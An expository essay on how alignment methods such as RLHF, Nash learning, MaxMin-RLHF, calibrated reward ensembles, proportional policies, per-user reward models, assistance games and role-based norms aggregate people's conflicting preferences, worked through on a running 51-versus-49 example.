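Among the three voters whose majorities form a cycle, two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Suppose a policy gives each response a third of the time and its rival always answers A. The policy ties when it answers A, which counts as half a win. It wins with probability 1/3 when it answers B and 2/3 when it answers C. Its average is 1/2, and by symmetry it is also 1/2 against B, C or any mixture of the three. Any other policy can be beaten. For instance, one that answers A 40% of the time and B and C 30% each wins only 48% of the time against a rival that always answers C. The solution is therefore to give each response a third of the time. A reward model would score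 all three responses equally, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* points out that chance variation in training would then probably make the chatbot favour one of them.

The same work proves that the equilibrium is a maximal lottery, the outcome of a voting rule from 1965. The rule gives each response a probability, chosen so that no other set of probabilities beats it by majority preference on average. If one response beats every other by a majority, the rule always chooses it. In the running example, Nash learning therefore always picks A in both Case I and Case II, and it would switch entirely to B if two of the 51 people who prefer A joined the 49 who prefer B.

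Nash learning replaces the Borda rule with another voting rule, maximal lotteries. Adding exact copies of a response doesn't affect the result, but Halpern and colleagues note in their survey that near-copies can, however close they are to the original. *Jackpot!* cites a proof that only this rule meets versions of Arrow's main conditions adapted to random choice. Maximal lotteries also offer the best worst-case guarantee on average utility when each annotator makes one comparison.

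Gaining support can also lower a response's probability, which *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists as a failure of monotonicity. In a three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the majority margin between the other two. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. Every margin is then 20 points, and each response gets a probability of one third. If another 10% of people come to prefer A to B, that margin grows to 40 points, C's probability rises to one half, and A's falls to one quarter.

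Munos and colleagues tested the method on text summarisation, training their policy against a blend of itself and the original model. They used a large language model to judge the results, and the best version beat an RLHF baseline in about 60% of comparisons. They caution against treating this as a direct comparison of the two approaches, because one used a learned preference model and the other a learned reward model, and these may differ in quality.

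### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, keep reward functions but fit one for each group of people. They begin with what they call an impossibility result for single rewards. It concerns the gap between the reward a group gets from ordinary RLHF and the reward it would get from a policy trained for that group alone. The gap is at least a constant times

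ε × (1 − η),

where η is the group's share of the population and ε measures how much more distinctive its preferences are than those of other groups. The bound is therefore largest for small groups with unusual preferences.

"Impossibility" is a strong word for this theorem, which compares a shared policy with one tailored to a single group. When groups want different things, any shared policy, including one trained by MaxMin-RLHF, must leave some group with less than its own policy would give it.

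The method first sorts annotators into a fixed number of groups, each with its own reward model. It assigns each annotator to the model that best predicts her choices, refits each model to its assigned annotators, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. It then trains the chatbot in small steps, each time finding the group with the lowest expected reward and updating the chatbot to increase that group's reward.

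In a small experiment with the language model GPT-2, 80% of simulated users wanted film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% wanted short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. A larger experiment used the model Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating two groups of annotators. The table shows win rates against the original model, as judged by GPT-4.

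| Training | Reward model accuracy: majority / minority | Chatbot win rate: majority / minority |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward, groups 1:1 | 66.8% / 70.4% | 56.0% / 52.0% |
| Single reward, groups 2:1 | 72.8% / 48.8% | 57.8% / 44.0% |
| Single reward, groups 6:1 | 72.4% / 45.2% | 54.8% / 48.0% |
| Single reward, groups 10:1 | 71.6% / 42.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | 57.5% / 60.0% |

Once one group outnumbers the other by two to one, the single reward model's accuracy in predicting the minority's choices falls below chance. The win rates are harder to interpret than these accuracy figures because they come from only 50 test prompts. MaxMin-RLHF also appears to have learned from evenly mixed groups, so the fair comparison is with the first row, where its advantage is 1.5 points for one group and 8 for the other.

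MaxMin-RLHF takes its aggregation rule from egalitarian philosophy. The rule depends on the zero point of each group's utilities, which comparisons do not determine. In Case I of the running example, the policy that does best for the worse-off group picks B 91% of the time and A 9%, which gives both groups 0.909. Adding 1 to all the utilities of the 49 changes none of their choices, but they no longer count as worse off, and the best policy is then to pick A, the option they like least, every time. Designers therefore have to choose the zero points as well as the number of groups. Each group counts equally whatever its size, so a group of one would have as much protection as a group of 99.

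### Reproducing the disagreement

A set of reward functions could reproduce disagreement instead of resolving it. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) call such a set an ensemble and give each function a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that favour one response equals the share of people who prefer it. Two functions are enough for the running example, one that ranks A, B, C with weight 0.51 and one that ranks B, C, A with weight 0.49.

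Developers don't need to know which annotator gave which answer, only what share preferred each response. Halpern and colleagues measure an ensemble's error as the average squared difference between its shares and the true ones. They prove that the number of functions needed to keep the error below ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε, however many people there are. Finding the functions is harder. If P ≠ NP, as is widely conjectured, no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated ensemble, even for a single prompt with the shares known exactly.

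In practice, the ensembles are built by adding one reward model at a time and training each on the remaining error. They had a lower error than the best possible single reward function. That error is easy to beat because a single function used in this way predicts that everyone agrees about every pair, so its squared error on a 51–49 split is at least 0.24.

Comparisons also don't determine which ensemble is right. Suppose half the people rank the responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. Every comparison splits 50–50, as it would if half ranked them B, A, C and half C, A, B. But B is nobody's favourite in the first population and half the people's favourite in the second.

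Some functions in a calibrated ensemble may represent extreme views. Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can remove functions whose rate of disagreement with the population is far higher than necessary, with only a limited loss of calibration. But developers have to decide how unusual an opinion must be to count as an outlier, and therefore which minorities' views to drop.

Developers must decide how to get an answer from an ensemble, and Halpern and colleagues describe several ways. The system can show the user several answers, merge them into one, choose the function that best fits a preference the user has stated, or pick a function at random according to the weights. Merging the answers requires an aggregation rule, and picking a function at random is also an aggregation rule.

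Kim and colleagues build random choice into their method. They object that both RLHF and Nash learning can give a slim majority complete control. Their main condition is that a response's probability must be at least α times the share of people who rank it first, for some positive α. Random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and gives her favourite response, achieves α = 1. But it requires knowing how many people rank each response first, and the 50–50 example shows that comparisons may not reveal this.

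They therefore work out which distributions of first choices are consistent with the comparisons and choose a policy close to them. In the running example, at most 51% of people can rank A first, because only 51% prefer it to B. At most 49% can rank B first, and nobody can rank C first. The shares must add up to 100%, so exactly 51% rank A first and 49% rank B first, and a fully proportional policy picks A and B at those rates.

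Kim and colleagues also limit what a group can gain by lying about its preferences. If a share w of people rank a response first, that group cannot raise the response's probability above γ₁w + γ₂, where γ₁ is positive and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1. A group could therefore make its favourite response certain only if it included everyone.

The next table compares the methods on the running example, assuming that annotators make no mistakes. For MaxMin-RLHF, we also assume that developers somehow know the utilities on a common scale.

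| Method | Case I: choice (average utility) | Case II: choice (average utility) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | B (0.949) | B (0.541) |
| Nash learning | A (0.510) | A (0.951) |
| MaxMin-RLHF | B 91%, A 9% (0.909) | A 90%, B 10% (0.910) |
| Proportional policy | A 51%, B 49% (0.725) | A 51%, B 49% (0.750) |

The proportional policy avoids the worst result in both cases but never achieves the best one. It depends only on first choices, so it would never select a compromise that everyone ranked a close second. Kim and colleagues offer a setting that moves the policy gradually from proportionality towards the response that wins a majority against every other response. Developers can't determine the right value for this setting from the comparisons.

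### A reward model for each user

Many disagreements between users don't need to be settled. If one person wants brief answers and another wants long ones, a chatbot can give each what she wants. If each of the 100 people in the running example could have the option she prefers, the average utility would be 1 in both cases.

Few users will make enough comparisons to train a whole reward model. Low-rank methods such as LoRe (Bose et al., 2025) instead learn a small number of basic reward functions from everyone's data. Each person's reward function is a weighted sum of these, so the system only has to learn that person's weights. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) reports that earlier work found ten comparisons can be enough for a new user.

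Personal models cannot settle decisions that affect everyone. An online community has one moderation policy, and a charity can give a crate of food to only one recipient. Even a private answer may affect other people, as when someone asks for help with a fraud. Many researchers also want to limit personalisation because it may reinforce a user's existing views, but any such limit is itself a decision made for all users.

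Freedman accepts this and reintroduces voting explicitly. In her design, a jury of personal reward models ranks several candidate responses, and a voting rule picks the winner. She tested it on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, whose moral weights she set by hand. Juries of 30 voted on questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft under four rules: plurality, Borda, Copeland and instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first choices. When all the jurors came from one century, the same response won most often under all four rules in seven of nine cases. With jurors from all three centuries, this happened on one of the three questions. On marriage, plurality and instant runoff most often chose the answer that 16th-century juries preferred, while Borda and Copeland most often chose the 20th-century favourite.

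The people in this example are invented, so it is not evidence of real opinion, but it shows that the voting rule can matter most where people disagree most. An advantage of the design is that anyone can inspect the rule and argue for a different one.

Freedman also replaces jurors as values change, keeping only those recruited in the last ω rounds. If the population's values move by at most δ per round, out-of-date jurors add at most (ω − 1)δ/2 to the gap between the jury and the current population. A smaller ω reduces this error but leaves fewer jurors, who may represent the population less well.

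### Uncertainty about the reward

A machine could also treat the reward function as unknown. In an assistance game, a person and a machine share one reward function, but only the person knows it. The machine has to learn it from what she does and says, so it has an incentive to ask questions and take her objections into account.

Suppose a machine maximises average utility in the running example and assigns equal probability to Cases I and II. If it must act now, it should choose B, whose expected average is 0.745, compared with 0.731 for A. If it can first find out which case is real, it can choose B in Case I and A in Case II, for an expected average of 0.95. It should therefore ask, unless asking reduces average utility by more than about 0.2.

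Rohin Shah has pointed out what happens when such a machine has learned all it can. It may still give several reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on the probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on. But if nothing it does will change those probabilities, the best policy is the one that maximises the expected value of

q₁R₁ + q₂R₂ + …,

which is a single function. From then on the machine behaves like one whose designers wrote that function down, and it has no further reason to defer to anyone. If its model of human error is wrong, it may reach this point while confident in a bad function.

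Uncertainty is still useful before then. It gives the machine a reason to check before doing something irreversible and to let people stop it, because their wish to stop it is evidence about the reward. New situations also raise new questions, so a machine whose designers allowed for enough possibilities might keep learning for a long time.

But uncertainty and disagreement are different problems. Designers could treat the two groups' utility functions as rival hypotheses about the reward, with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. Maximising expected reward would then mean maximising the average utility of all 100 people. The probabilities would act as Harsanyi's weights, and the utility functions would need a common scale for the same reason. No observation could show that the 51 were right and the 49 wrong, so the machine could not resolve the disagreement by collecting more data.

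### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that one scale can rank everything people value. They propose that developers instead align each AI system with norms suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected negotiate those norms. We already hold human professionals to such norms. Patients with opposing religions can agree on what a pharmacist should do, even though they would never agree on how to rank all possible worlds.

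When a system is limited to a role, many questions don't arise. A pharmacy assistant needs rules for privacy, honesty and dangerous requests, which people may accept for different reasons, but it needs no view on how large the human population should be. The proposal is least complete for the broadest roles. A general-purpose assistant may receive any request, so its norms would have to cover nearly as many questions as the values they replace.

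Before anyone could build such a system, somebody would have to specify:

- where the role begins and ends;
- who counts as affected, and who speaks for people who cannot negotiate;
- what happens if the negotiations fail, since this determines how hard each side can bargain;
- which norm takes priority when two of them conflict;
- who interprets the norms in new cases, and how people can change them.

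In the running example, negotiated norms would have the same problem as a written constitution. Both groups could accept a norm against choosing C, but they would still disagree about A and B. If a norm required a vote, they would have to agree on the voting rule.

### The reward function behind a policy

Developers who never write down a reward function still end up with a policy, and in most cases we can work backwards from the policy to a reward. We only have to invert the formula for ideal RLHF training, which multiplies each response's original probability by exp(k·r) and rescales. If π₀ is the original policy and π the final one, and both give every response some chance, then the reward function

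r(y) = (1/k) × log(π(y)/π₀(y))

would have led to exactly the same policy. It does not matter whether the developers used a game, an ensemble, a jury or a list of norms. If the chatbot was originally equally likely to answer A, B or C, the one-third solution to the cycle corresponds to equal rewards. For the proportional policy with k = 1, A's reward is 0.04 higher than B's, and C's would have to be extremely low.

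This reward function describes what the policy does, but it does not measure anyone's welfare or give any reason to think the policy is fair. The methods still differ in important ways, including how well they protect minorities and whether people can see and challenge the rule. But when 51 people want A, 49 want B and all of them must live with the result, any policy gives A some probability between 0 and 1, and choosing that number settles the dispute. Declining to choose does not avoid this, because it also has consequences that some of the 100 people will like more than others do.
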